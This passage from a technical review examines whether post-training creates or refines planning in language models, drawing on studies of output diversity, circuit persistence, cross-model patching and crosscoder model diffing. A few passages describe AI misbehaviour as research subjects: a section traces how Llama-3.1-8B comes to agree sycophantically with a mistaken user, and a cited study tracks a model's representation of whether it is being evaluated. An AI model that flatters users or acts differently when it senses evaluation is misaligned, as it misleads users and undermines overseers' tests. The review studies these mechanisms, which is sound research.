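Li and colleagues call this structure an implicit blueprint. A language model's internal states depend only on the preceding text, so all 100 answers start from the same state and differ only because the model samples different tokens. If that starting state firmly determined a phrase later in the answer, the phrase would appear in nearly every sample. The base model's answers had no such phrases, so its starting state probably did not firmly determine any particular wording.

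A model whose samples end differently may still have planned in each one, after writing the first few words. In the carrot couplet, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku represented both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, and the first words of the second line could help decide between them.

The base model may also have spread its predictions across several kinds of text. A question about gene editing could begin a textbook chapter, an exam paper or a forum thread, and each would continue differently. Li and colleagues point out that a prompt rarely specifies everything about the document that follows. The chat format removes much of this uncertainty for a tuned model, so the two versions had somewhat different tasks.

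### Why an agent might need predictable text

Li and colleagues argue that the narrowing helps a tuned model act towards a goal over hundreds of tokens, because doing so reliably requires the model to predict what it will write later. A base model is instead trained to represent the full range of text that people might write. The researchers therefore expect a trade-off between acting well and predicting other people's text.

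They explain this with the Bellman equation from reinforcement learning, which gives the value *V* of being in a situation *s*:

*V*(*s*) = max over actions *a* of [*R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*)]

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *P* is the probability that action *a* leads to situation *s′*, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the action doesn't affect the next situation, the sum is the same for every action, so the agent should take the largest immediate reward and planning is useless. Planning can help more when the agent has more control over what happens next.

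For a language model, much of the uncertainty comes from its own sampling. Suppose one opening gets a reward of 1 if the model later writes a particular ending and 0 otherwise, while a safer opening always gets 0.5. If the model writes that ending 30% of the time, the first opening has an expected reward of 0.3 and the safer one is better, but at 90% the first opening's expected reward rises to 0.9. Anchor spans would help in the same way, because the model would reliably return to them.

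This is a plausible reason for tuning to encourage planning. But it only explains why planning would be useful to a model, and a model could acquire predictable habits without using them to plan. Base models are also somewhat more capable than the argument implies, because each sampled word becomes part of the context and the model can adjust the rest of its answer to fit an unexpected word.

As Li and colleagues expected, the tuned models were worse than the base models at predicting text from nine collections, including conversations with chat assistants. They remained worse after both versions had trained further on the same text. When asked to supply the last word of a passage, the base Llama 2 7B was right 68% of the time and the tuned version 57%, but the 70-billion-parameter versions differed by only about one percentage point.

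On its own text, by contrast, the tuned model was very confident, giving its most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. The lower variety of its answers does not fully explain this gap, because the tuned model remained more confident when Li and colleagues adjusted the sampling to make the two versions about equally varied.

### Predictable text without a plan

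Confidence and overlap are easy to mistake for planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which only requires adding 2 to the last number. When the model has just written 6, its internal state represents 6 and perhaps 8. A probe can still learn to predict the number three places ahead, because it is always the current number plus 6. The probe therefore predicts 12 correctly, even though the model has not yet computed 12 and doesn't need it to write 8 or 10.

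The other measures would fail in the same way. A hundred samples from this model would be identical, so the entire output would count as one anchor span. The model would also assign a probability near 1 to every token it generated.

An anchor span could arise even if nothing in the previous paragraphs prepared for it. If tuning has made "It is important to note that" a very common way to begin a final paragraph, the model will usually write the phrase, one token after another, once it reaches that paragraph, so most samples will contain it. Only a causal experiment could show that the phrase was part of a plan.

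### Base-model probes on tuned text

Li and colleagues also trained linear probes on the hidden states in layer 28 of Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, to predict tokens one, two or three places beyond the next one. The probes were more accurate for the tuned model processing its own text than for the base model processing its own.

They attribute this to the tuned model writing more predictable text. *ParaScopes* (2025), a study of what models' activations encode about upcoming paragraphs, cites this work as evidence that preference training changes how models represent future text. The probes don't establish this, because both the text and the states differ between the two versions. Three tokens is also a short distance, often within a single stock phrase. On ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes became steadily less accurate with distance.

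A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, either. In a test with an artificial grammar of 32 tokens, *Internal Planning in Language Models* found that even two-layer probes gave unstable measurements of the information a small model had about its later output.

Li and colleagues then gave each model the other's text. Probes on the base model's states predicted the tuned model's upcoming tokens better than probes on the tuned model's states predicted the base model's. Li and colleagues suggest that the tuned model may contain a subset of the information in the base model. This fits the idea that tuning selects from what the base model could already do, as expected if reward training mainly makes some of the base model's answers more likely.

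The asymmetry is weaker evidence for selection than it seems, because tuned text is easier for almost any reader to predict. Even if both models' states contained equally useful information about any text, the base model would do better in this exchange because it had the easier text. A fairer comparison would measure how much better the tuned model's states predict the same text than the base model's states do. If the two did equally well, tuning would have added little information about the next few tokens that a linear probe can detect. Li and colleagues do not discuss this comparison.

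But the result counts against one strong version of the view that tuning creates planning. If the tuned model's answers depended on information that the base model entirely lacked, the base model's states should predict those answers poorly, yet they predicted them fairly well, at least over one to three tokens.

### Where the variety disappears

Later studies confirm that tuned models give much less varied answers, and they help explain why. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of choices that a model has at each step, which they call the branching factor. They calculate it from the entropy of the model's output, a measure of uncertainty:

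branching factor = exp(total entropy of the answer / number of tokens)

A model that always chose among four equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 4. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, tuning divided the branching factor by two to five. The reduction was sometimes much larger at the start of an answer, for example from 12 to 1.2. If those values held for ten tokens, the base model would have about 62 billion equally likely ways to begin and the tuned model about six.

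Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor usually falls as an answer gets longer, in base models as well as tuned ones, so tuning is not what makes answers more predictable as they go on. They attribute most of the decline to the model's own earlier text, which narrows what can follow. They could reverse the decline for a while by inserting something unexpected.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured how much of a base model's output variety survived along several training routes. Supervised fine-tuning removed an average of 62% of it across 15 tasks on the route to a reasoning model, and 38% on the route to an instruct model. Models that skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning kept at least 71%, with a median of 94%.

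Supervised fine-tuning reduced output diversity more than reinforcement learning did. This counts against the argument that models narrow their text in order to act. If that argument were right, reinforcement learning should have caused the larger loss, because it trains the model on its own text. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* suggests a simpler cause, that the training responses were too uniform because they came from only two teacher models.

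*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) found a similar effect in Gemma-2-2B, the model that Nainani and colleagues used for their programming tasks. Longer supervised fine-tuning led the model to put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning, as measured with 100 samples per mathematics problem. Li and colleagues compared base models with final tuned models, so their anchor spans could also have come largely from supervised fine-tuning.

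*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that, on creative writing prompts, tuned models' stories became more similar in overall meaning but still contradicted one another about what happened. If a model used the same plan for all of these stories, that plan did not determine the plot.

The loss of variety also seems avoidable. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) tested annotation-anchoring, a modified form of fine-tuning. On stories, it closed about 85% of the gap in variety between a fine-tuned 2.5-billion-parameter model and its base model. Its stories were much more varied than those from ordinary fine-tuning at the same judged quality. This suggests that stories can be good without being as predictable as ordinary fine-tuning makes them.

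The same study found that larger base models give more varied answers. Larger models also tended to plan rhymes better in Maar and colleagues' experiments. These results come from different models and tasks, but they suggest that planning and variety can increase together. More varied answers are therefore not enough to show that a base model plans less.

Yang and colleagues think that tuning mainly leads a model onto predictable paths that were available before tuning. When they started a base model's answer with a few words in the style of a tuned model, such as "Sure", its branching factor fell about as much as it does after tuning. This is better evidence for selection than the exchanged probes because the base model is producing the more predictable text, but it only concerns predictability. To test whether the two models also share a plan, one could give both the same opening words,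 find a phrase that both usually reach, and suppress its early representation in each. If the words before the phrase changed in both models, the plan would predate tuning, but if they changed only in the tuned model, tuning would have added planning to a path that the base model could already follow without it.

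## Whether fine-tuning keeps the circuits it starts from

Whether tuning creates planning or refines it depends partly on whether the tuned model still uses its base model's circuit. Researchers have rarely traced a planning circuit in both versions of a model. Nainani and colleagues came close when they found competing plans in base Gemma-2-2B, but they looked only at MLP features. For several simpler tasks, other groups have compared whole circuits before and after fine-tuning (any further training of a pretrained model). They usually found that the old circuit survived and became stronger. The main exception was tasks the base model did badly.

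### Finding the right box

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied entity tracking, which means keeping track of what a text has said about several things. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on) and end with "Box F contains the". The right answer is "apple", and guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. The list names each object before its box, but the final sentence names the box first, so the model can't answer by finding the same phrase earlier and copying what followed it.

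The study compared LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, with three models fine-tuned from it, either by other developers or for the study itself. Vicuna-7B was trained on user-shared conversations, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were trained on arithmetic. Goat used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. FLoat did not use LoRA.

To find the circuit in the base model, they used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. They ran the model on a normal prompt and on a scrambled one with different objects, boxes and question. They then replaced the signal along one path with the signal from the scrambled run and calculated

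score = (probability of the right answer after patching − original probability) / original probability

The paths with the most negative scores matter most. Prakash and colleagues began with the attention heads that directly affect the output, worked back to the heads that affect those, then dropped the heads that contributed little. This left 72 heads in four groups.

They used patching again to find out what the heads carry. Suppose the answer is third in one list, and copying some heads' outputs from that run into a run on a second list makes the model name the third object there. Those heads must carry a position in the list, since the two lists have no objects in common. With tests like this, they worked out the main steps:

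1. Heads at an earlier mention of the box label collect information about that part of the list.
2. Heads at the label in the question work out the position of the matching object.
3. Heads at the last token receive this position.
4. Other heads at the last token use the position to find the object and copy it.

Prakash and colleagues then ran these 72 heads in all four models, with every other head fixed at its average output. Random sets of 72 heads scored about zero.

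| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | Base model's circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% |

The base model's circuit survived fine-tuning. In the arithmetic models, the circuit alone outperformed the whole base model. But it accounts for only 7 of the 16 percentage points by which Goat outscored LLaMA-7B.

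Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits directly in Goat and FLoat and found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones. Fine-tuning doesn't add heads to a model, so the extra ones must have existed in LLaMA-7B without contributing much to this task. In the tuned models, they performed the same functions as the original heads. Prakash and colleagues therefore conclude that fine-tuning enhanced an existing mechanism. This fairly describes the procedure the model follows, but more than half of the heads that carry it out are new to the circuit.

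Of the three tuned models, Vicuna most resembles an ordinary instruction-tuned model, and its accuracy hardly changed. The study is therefore good evidence that training on conversations can preserve a circuit, but its evidence that tuning strengthens circuits comes from the models tuned on arithmetic.

### Patching from the tuned model into the base model

Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching to find which step had improved. Ordinary patching copies activations between runs of one model on two different prompts. The cross-model version runs the base and tuned models on the same prompt and copies activations from the tuned model into the base model. If the base model then does better, the copied activations contain something useful that the base model's original activations lacked, and the rest of the base model can use it.

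Copying in the tuned models' outputs for the heads that fetch the object raised LLaMA-7B to their full accuracy. Doing the same for the heads that carry the position also helped considerably. The second result is informative because fine-tuning could have changed how the model encodes positions so much that the base model could no longer use them.

It is less certain where the improvement occurs. The heads that fetch the object come last, and their output already contains the answer. Copying that output from the tuned model into the base model therefore gives the base model the tuned model's answer, however the tuned model found it. Copying the output of the heads that carry the position provides better evidence, because the base model still has to use the position to find the object. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the extra heads and improvements in the original ones both contributed.

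The same method could be used to study rhymes. One could give both versions of Gemma2 9B the same first line, copy the tuned model's state at the line break into the base model, and let the base model write the second line. If the base model prepared for its rhymes as well as the tuned model does, tuning must have improved the stored plan, and the base model could already use a good one. If the copied state made no difference, tuning more likely improved how later positions use the plan. Copying the whole state would also transfer any direction that tuning had added, even one that an autoencoder trained on the base model had missed.

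### Covered and removed abilities

Nobody knows the true mechanism in a released language model in advance, so Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, used small models whose abilities they controlled. They built some with Tracr, which turns a short program directly into transformer weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar.

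In the main experiment, a model learned during pretraining to count how often a given letter, usually "a" but sometimes "b", appeared in a string. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to count only "b". In some of the training sets, every string contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could succeed by counting "a" and adding one. They call such a small addition to an existing ability a wrapper.

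A model with such a wrapper no longer gives the number of "a"s, but the researchers found signs that it kept the old ability. They removed the neurons whose removal most improved the counting of "a"s. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing only 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and made the new one worse. In most cases, probes could also still read the number of "a"s from the middle of the network.

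In their third test, reverse fine-tuning, they trained the model on the original task again. A model that still has an ability should recover it faster than a model without it can learn it. The model could count "a" again within 100 to 1,000 steps when "b" had been fairly common in pretraining, and after about 3,000 steps when "b" had been very rare. A comparison model that had learned to count "b" in pretraining needed 4,500 steps to learn to count "a", and learned it only at the higher learning rate.

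Jain and colleagues found something similar in small language models trained on children's stories, which they fine-tuned to stop writing plot twists. One method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a model that had seen no twists in pretraining. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the model that had previously written twists did so in 56% of its stories, compared with 31% for the other.

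The counting models were fine-tuned at either a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate. Models with little pretraining on "b" learned to count it properly only at the higher rate, and only if some fine-tuning strings broke the rule that there was one more "b" than "a". In the Tracr models, attention shifted away from "a" only when the rate was high and the shortcut of counting "a" and adding one never worked. Fine-tuning could therefore teach a model a new ability, but not when a small correction to an old one was enough.

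A wrapper for planning might be a small change that starts the base model's existing rhyme planning whenever a user asks for a poem. The wrapper would be new, but it would be natural to call the result refinement. The tests show whether an old ability survives, but they don't rule out a new one developing beside it. A tuned model might keep the base model's habit of improvising and also gain a planning circuit.

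### Amplified heads and changed connections

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about how much fine-tuning changes a circuit. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2-small on prompts such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", where the correct next word is the indirect object, "Rebecca".

Earlier researchers had mapped this circuit. Some heads detect that "Mark" occurs twice, others turn attention away from "Mark", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name. The circuit also has backup heads, which take over if the name movers stop working, and negative heads, which lower the score of the right name.

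Chhabra and colleagues trained the model on 6,360 sentences for up to 100 passes and measured the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. This difference was 3.55 in the original model, 11.56 after three passes and 26.83 after 100. They identified three reasons for the increase:

- The existing heads did their jobs more strongly.
- Heads from outside the circuit began to do the same jobs.
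- Some backup heads became name movers. The contribution of one of them rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

The negative heads also became stronger, although they work against the right answer. Tuning seems to have strengthened the whole circuit without redesigning it. The new heads mattered most early in training. They contributed 2.2 of the circuit's 11.5 points after three passes, but only 0.41 of 26.65 after 100.

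Fine-tuning can keep the same heads in a circuit but change what they do. When Chhabra and colleagues trained the model to give the wrong name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark", the score difference fell to −11.06 after five passes. The name movers were still active but now promoted "Mark". Retraining on correct sentences restored the original mechanism. Only listing the heads in each circuit could have missed this reversal, so a comparison of planning circuits would also have to test what the shared heads do.

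An appendix covers a GPT-2 model that other developers had instruction-tuned on Dolly, a public set of instructions and responses. The model's score difference was 5.39, and the circuit that Chhabra and colleagues found in it reproduced 98% of that difference. Instruction tuning may therefore strengthen a circuit even when the training data don't target the circuit's task.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argued that earlier studies had found so little new in fine-tuned models because the base models could already do the tasks. They chose five kinds of mathematics problem, including addition and subtraction, number sequences and least common multiples. Pythia-1.4B solved 16% to 40% of the problems, depending on the kind, before fine-tuning and 79% to 100% after full fine-tuning of its weights.

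They looked at the connections between components as well as the components themselves. For each connection, they used gradients to estimate how much the output would change if the connection carried the signal from an altered problem, and they kept the top 5% as the circuit. They repeated this at a series of checkpoints during training and calculated

change rate = average, over successive checkpoints, of (number of items added or removed) / (number of items in the first circuit)

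On three of the tasks, this rate was two to three times as high for connections as for components. Most of the changed connections were in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by changing connections.

They also tested whether the changed connections matter by fine-tuning the model again with LoRA, giving extra trainable weights to the five layers where connections had changed most. The model solved 82.7% of addition and subtraction problems, compared with 77.5% when five randomly chosen layers received the extra weights. The layers that changed most seem to be useful places to train.

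The fact that connections change more than components is still weak evidence for a new mechanism. A component stays in the circuit as long as any of its important connections do. If a head loses nine of its ten connections and gains nine others, that counts as 18 changes to connections and none to components. Connections are therefore likely to change more in almost any comparison. A connection scoring near the 5% cut-off may also enter and leave the circuit several times, with each move counted as a change.

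Wang and colleagues checked that altering some of the problems disturbed Pythia's circuits less than an untrained model's. A more useful control would be to measure how much the circuits change when the model trains on unrelated text. They also did not work out what the components do, so it's unclear whether the changed circuit solves problems in a new way.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new circuit. Goat's circuit for the boxes task grew from 72 heads to 175, an increase of more than 140% by a simple count of components. Prakash and colleagues call this enhancement because the added heads do the same jobs as the old ones, but Wang and colleagues would have had reason to call it a new circuit.

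### How much the base model's ability matters

The results so far fit the idea that tuning builds more when the base model is worse at the task. GPT-2-small gets about 98% of the indirect objects right, and its circuit changed least. LLaMA-7B found the right object 66% of the time, and arithmetic training added about 100 heads to its circuit. Pythia was worst at its tasks, and Wang and colleagues report new circuits after tuning. But the studies used different models, training data and measurements, so the pattern could easily have another cause.

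In one of two better tests, Chhabra and colleagues also studied a task that GPT-2-small does well without fine-tuning, which is to complete "The war lasted from the year 17XX to the year 17" with a later year. They found the circuit with the same gradient method as Wang and colleagues, and after fine-tuning it was similar to the original. The method therefore doesn't always find new circuits after fine-tuning, though they did not calculate a change rate.

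Jain and colleagues varied how much practice a model got at counting "b" in pretraining. When it had enough practice, fine-tuning made it use that ability more. When it had very little, fine-tuning added a wrapper to its ability to count "a" or, under the right conditions, taught it to count "b" almost from scratch. This is the best evidence that the result of fine-tuning depends on what the base model can already do, but the result also depended on the learning rate and on whether the training data allowed a shortcut.

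For planning, the explanation predicts different results on different tasks. Base Qwen-3 models chose between "a" and "an" at least as well as the tuned ones, so tuning probably kept the circuit for this choice. Both the base and tuned versions of Gemma2 9B store the rhyme at the line break, so tuning probably kept that circuit too, and perhaps strengthened it. Tuning is more likely to have created a new circuit for the arithmetic stories, where no base Qwen-3 model became good at writing "is" before "1".

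Cross-model patching is another way to test whether the base model already had a working connection from the number to the verb. It would involve copying the tuned model's state just before the verb into the base model, one layer at a time. In the late layers, that state probably already encodes the verb "is", so only a state from an earlier layer, which encodes the number but not yet the verb, would test the connection.

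It is uncertain how far these studies apply to planning. In all the circuit comparisons, the model uses information in the prompt to produce a single answer. A model that plans has to represent a word that isn't in the text yet and let it affect several tokens. This probably takes more steps, which gives tuning more places to add something. But instruction tuning covers many different tasks, so it trains each one much less intensively than 100 passes through sentences of the same form would. That makes large changes to a particular planning circuit less likely.

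### A user's opinion in Llama-3.1-8B

Comparisons of released base and instruct models address the question more directly than experiments with narrow fine-tuning. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* compares the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B. In the instruct model, agreeing with a mistaken user happens in two steps. From about layer 12, a few attention heads bring the user's opinion to the last token. From layer 17, other heads retrieve an answer that is already biased by that opinion.

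The opinion heads seem to carry a reference to the user's preferred answer, not the answer itself. Copying these heads' outputs into an unrelated question raised the probability of the first question's answer only about a fifth as much as copying the retrieval heads' outputs did. The mechanism resembles planning in that an early representation determines a later choice, but the preferred answer is already in the prompt.

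Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads and nine of the ten strongest retrieval heads were the same in both versions of the model. The top opinion heads had an average effect more than twice as large in the tuned model, but this probably exaggerates how much tuning strengthened them. The researchers picked these heads because they were strong in the tuned model, so one would expect them to be somewhat weaker in any other model.

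But the figures for all the heads point the same way. When the researchers predicted each head's effect in the tuned model from its effect in the base model, they found a slope of 1.33 and a correlation of 0.68 for the early layers. For the later layers, the slope was 1.01 and the correlation 0.96. In this kind of regression, dividing the slope by the correlation shows how much more widely the effects vary in one model than in the other:

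early layers: 1.33 / 0.68 ≈ 2.0
later layers: 1.01 / 0.96 ≈ 1.05

The effects of the early heads varied about twice as much in the tuned model, while those of the later heads hardly changed, so selection can't be the whole explanation. The lower correlation in the early layers also means some heads gained or lost importance relative to others, so tuning didn't simply double every effect.

The comparison could have missed a mechanism created by tuning, because it used only questions on which both versions first answered correctly and then gave in to the user. If tuning had made the model sycophantic in some new way on other questions, the comparison would have excluded them. A study of planning that used only couplets planned by both models would have the same bias towards finding refinement.

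Other work on released checkpoints also suggests that fine-tuning amplifies existing representations. Laubrock cites a 2026 study by Heidari and colleagues that tracked one model's representation of whether someone is evaluating it. The base model already had this representation, and supervised fine-tuning made it stronger.

### Information that a base model has but doesn't use

A base model can also fail at a task even when it has the information it needs, as in Laubrock's tests with negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock measured how well the answers separated true statements from false ones. A score of 0 is chance, 4.54 is the maximum, and a negative score means that the model tended to rate false statements as more likely to be true.

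| Model | Probe on the base model | Base model's answers | Answers after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |

These results suggest that a base model may do very badly at a task and still have most of what it needs to do it. If a base model fails to plan on some task, that would therefore not show that tuning had to build a whole planning circuit.

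One of the two methods Laubrock used to find what had changed was model stitching, which feeds the lower layers of one version into the upper layers of the other. Both models judged the negated statements well when the first 8 layers came from the base model and the rest from the tuned one, but not when the first 16 came from the base model. The changes in layers 9 to 16 were therefore essential to this ability.

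Cross-model patching then showed that tuning had improved the two models in different ways. In OLMo 2, Laubrock copied the tuned model's states for the words of the statement into the base model at layer 12, which alone produced 82% of the improvement. The base model's later layers could already use a good representation of a negated statement, and tuning had supplied one. In Apertus, copying the states for the statement never produced more than 23% of the improvement. Most of the change was in the tokens after the statement, where the model prepares its answer. Since two models of similar size gained the same ability through different changes, comparing planning in just one base model and its tuned version would not show what tuning does in general.

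The tuned model's states don't always work well in the base model. When Laubrock studied judgments of whether a person or an AI had written a text, some stitched versions of Apertus did worse than both the base and the tuned model. Combining the models can itself affect the result, so a planning experiment of this kind would need a control task on which the base and tuned models perform equally well.

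Laubrock also tested how much training such a change requires. He trained the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled examples of news articles written by people or AI. On new articles, the model's answers scored −0.30 without the examples and 4.28 with them. Examples with random labels had little effect. Probes trained on the base model's representations of the texts worked almost equally well on the tuned models, which suggests that the examples mainly changed how the model used those representations.

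The same examples made the model worse than chance at judging chat messages, with a score of −0.58. The features that distinguish AI-written news from human news tend to suggest the wrong answer in chats. A probe trained on the base model to recognise AI-written news made the same kind of mistake, and its scores for individual chats correlated with the tuned model's answers at 0.68. The training had given the model a new ability that relied on what the base model already represented.

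If a base model represents a coming rhyme but doesn't use it to plan, a fairly small number of well-written couplets might therefore be enough to connect that representation to planning. But rhymes may be harder to learn than Laubrock's judgments, because each judgment example directly trained the model on the one word that mattered, while a couplet gives only a weak signal about which earlier words prepare for the rhyme. A connection learned this way would also depend on the base model's representation of the rhyme, including any mistakes in it.

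## Searching for features found only in the tuned model

In most circuit comparisons, researchers start from a mechanism in the base model and check whether tuning kept it, so this method is better at showing what tuning kept than what it added. To find additions, researchers compare the two models' features directly.

### What a base-model dictionary can miss

Researchers often call the set of features in a sparse autoencoder a dictionary. It rebuilds each activation as a constant plus a sum over features:

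activation ≈ constant + Σ *f*ⱼ *d*ⱼ

Here *d*ⱼ is the direction of feature *j* and *f*ⱼ is how active the feature is. A base-model dictionary has no *d*ⱼ for a direction that only the tuned model uses, so anything the tuned model represents there will either become reconstruction error or appear as weak activity in features with similar directions. If the most similar feature has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the new direction, it can capture at most 0.4² = 16% of the new component's squared length, so a researcher would see only a slightly active old feature.

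A dictionary's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it has missed a feature for a particular planned word, because such a feature is active on very few tokens. If missing the feature left an extra 5% of the variance unexplained on one token in a thousand, the average would fall by only 0.005 percentage points. Nainani and colleagues used a base-model dictionary to search the instruct version of Gemma-2-2B, so they could have missed such features even if the dictionary's average accuracy was high.

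### How well dictionaries transfer

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained separate dictionaries on the base and tuned versions of three models. They then replaced a model's activations in a middle layer with a dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text. For the tuned Mistral-7B, the results were:

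| Activations in the middle layer | Loss | Variance explained | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.70 | – | – |
| Rebuilt with the tuned model's dictionary | 1.78 | 69% | 101 |
| Rebuilt with the base model's dictionary | 1.80 | 61% | 126 |
| Set to zero | 10.37 | – | – |

The base model's dictionary does almost as well as the tuned model's own on loss, but it uses more features and explains less of the variance. Some of the extra error could come from directions that tuning added, or tuning may only have shifted existing directions slightly.

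Transfer also worked on Qwen 1.5 0.5B but failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose base and tuned weights were unusually far apart. In all three models, dictionaries trained on one version were very bad at reconstructing a few exceptionally large activations from the other. These activations made up less than 1% of tokens, but they caused cascading errors that distorted the averages, so Kissane and colleagues excluded them from most of their measurements. In the tuned Mistral, 46% of them were on newlines. Some models store an upcoming rhyme on the newline, so excluding those tokens could remove evidence of planning, although nobody seems to have tested whether Mistral stores rhymes there.

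The researchers trained both kinds of dictionary on general text. Both dictionaries rebuilt the activations less well on about 50 instructions and the tuned Mistral's answers to them than on general text, and the base model's dictionary again did about as well as the tuned model's. But the tuned model's dictionary may itself lack features that matter mainly in chats, so matching it doesn't show that the base model's dictionary is complete.

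Updating an existing dictionary takes little extra training. Kissane and colleagues trained the base Mistral dictionary on 5 million more tokens, using the tuned model's activations, and it became about as good as one trained from scratch on 800 million. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use this kind of update to study tuning, by fine-tuning a dictionary trained before the model was tuned and tracking how its features change.

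### One dictionary for two models

Training two separate dictionaries and looking for unmatched features is unreliable, because even two dictionaries trained on the same model can contain quite different features. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder computes one activity *f*ⱼ for each feature from their combined activations. Each feature has two directions, one for rebuilding the base model's activations and one for rebuilding the tuned model's. Training minimizes

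loss = (base error)² + (tuned error)² + μ Σ *f*ⱼ (‖*d*ⱼ,base‖ + ‖*d*ⱼ,tuned‖)

where ‖*d*‖ is the length of a direction and μ sets the strength of the last term, the sparsity penalty. The penalty discourages the crosscoder from using many features at once.

If a feature helps to rebuild only the tuned model's activations, training should shrink its base direction towards zero. Researchers therefore label features by comparing the two lengths. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used the score

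½ × [(‖*d*ⱼ,tuned‖ − ‖*d*ⱼ,base‖) / (the longer of the two) + 1]

A score of 0 means that only the base model has the feature, 0.5 that both have it equally, and 1 that only the tuned model has it. They called a feature shared if it scored between 0.4 and 0.6, meaning the shorter direction is at least four-fifths as long as the longer. They called it tuned-only (their term is "chat-only") if it scored at least 0.9, meaning the base direction is at most one-fifth as long as the tuned direction.

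Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. They found between four and five thousand features specific to each model, but could not easily interpret most of them. Nearly all the shared features pointed in similar directions in the two models. But a few thousand pointed in almost unrelated or even opposed directions, and the researchers suspect that the tuned model uses those concepts in a new way.

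### How the sparsity penalty creates false novelties

Minder and colleagues applied the method to the base and instruct versions of Gemma-2-2B, the same pair that Nainani and colleagues studied. Their first crosscoder labelled 3,176 of its 73,728 features as tuned-only. Most of these labels were wrong, for two reasons that come from the sparsity penalty.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength *a* in one model, and the crosscoder represents it with a direction of length *n* whenever the feature's activity is 1. The relevant part of the loss is

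(*a* − *n*)² + μ*n*

which is smallest at *n* = *a* − μ/2, or at zero if *a* is less than μ/2. With μ = 0.6, a concept of strength 1 in the tuned model gets a direction of length 0.7. If the same concept has strength 0.25 in the base model, its base direction disappears completely. The feature then looks new, although tuning only made an old one four times stronger.

The other problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a base-only feature and a tuned-only feature. The penalty doesn't discourage this, because one shared feature with two directions costs exactly as much as two features with one direction each:

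*f* (‖*d*base‖ + ‖*d*tuned‖) = *f* ‖*d*base‖ + *f* ‖*d*tuned‖

Splitting is especially likely when both models have a concept but activate it on partly different texts. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of supposedly model-specific features that pointed in almost the same direction. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts, so the models seemed to represent the concept the same way but use it in different texts.

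Latent Scaling detects features that only seem new by measuring how much of each tuned-only feature is present in the base model. It finds the number β that makes β*f*ⱼ*d*ⱼ,tuned fit a model's activations as closely as possible. Dividing the base model's β by the tuned model's β gives a ratio that is near 0 if the feature is missing from the base model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. The ratio reveals shrinkage when it is calculated on the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and decoupling when it is calculated on the part that the crosscoder did reconstruct.

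They also trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which doesn't use the penalty. It keeps only the most active features, an average of 100 per token, and sets the others to zero. Shortening a direction no longer lowers the training loss, and splitting a concept into two features takes up two of the 100 places instead of one whenever both are active.

### The features that remained

The BatchTopK crosscoder had only 134 features classified as tuned-only, or 0.18% of the dictionary, and most of them passed the Latent Scaling test. This second crosscoder learned its own features, so the 134 are not simply those of the original 3,176 that passed the test. The number 134 is also not a firm upper limit. When Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 highest-scoring features from each crosscoder, more of those from BatchTopK passed the test, however strict they made it.

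Fifteen of the 134 features are described. Five concern refusals, including one that is active on requests for harmful instructions. Others are active when a user states something false, leaves out necessary information, makes a joke, asks about the model's own experiences, or requests a rewrite or summary of a text. About 40% of all 134 are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

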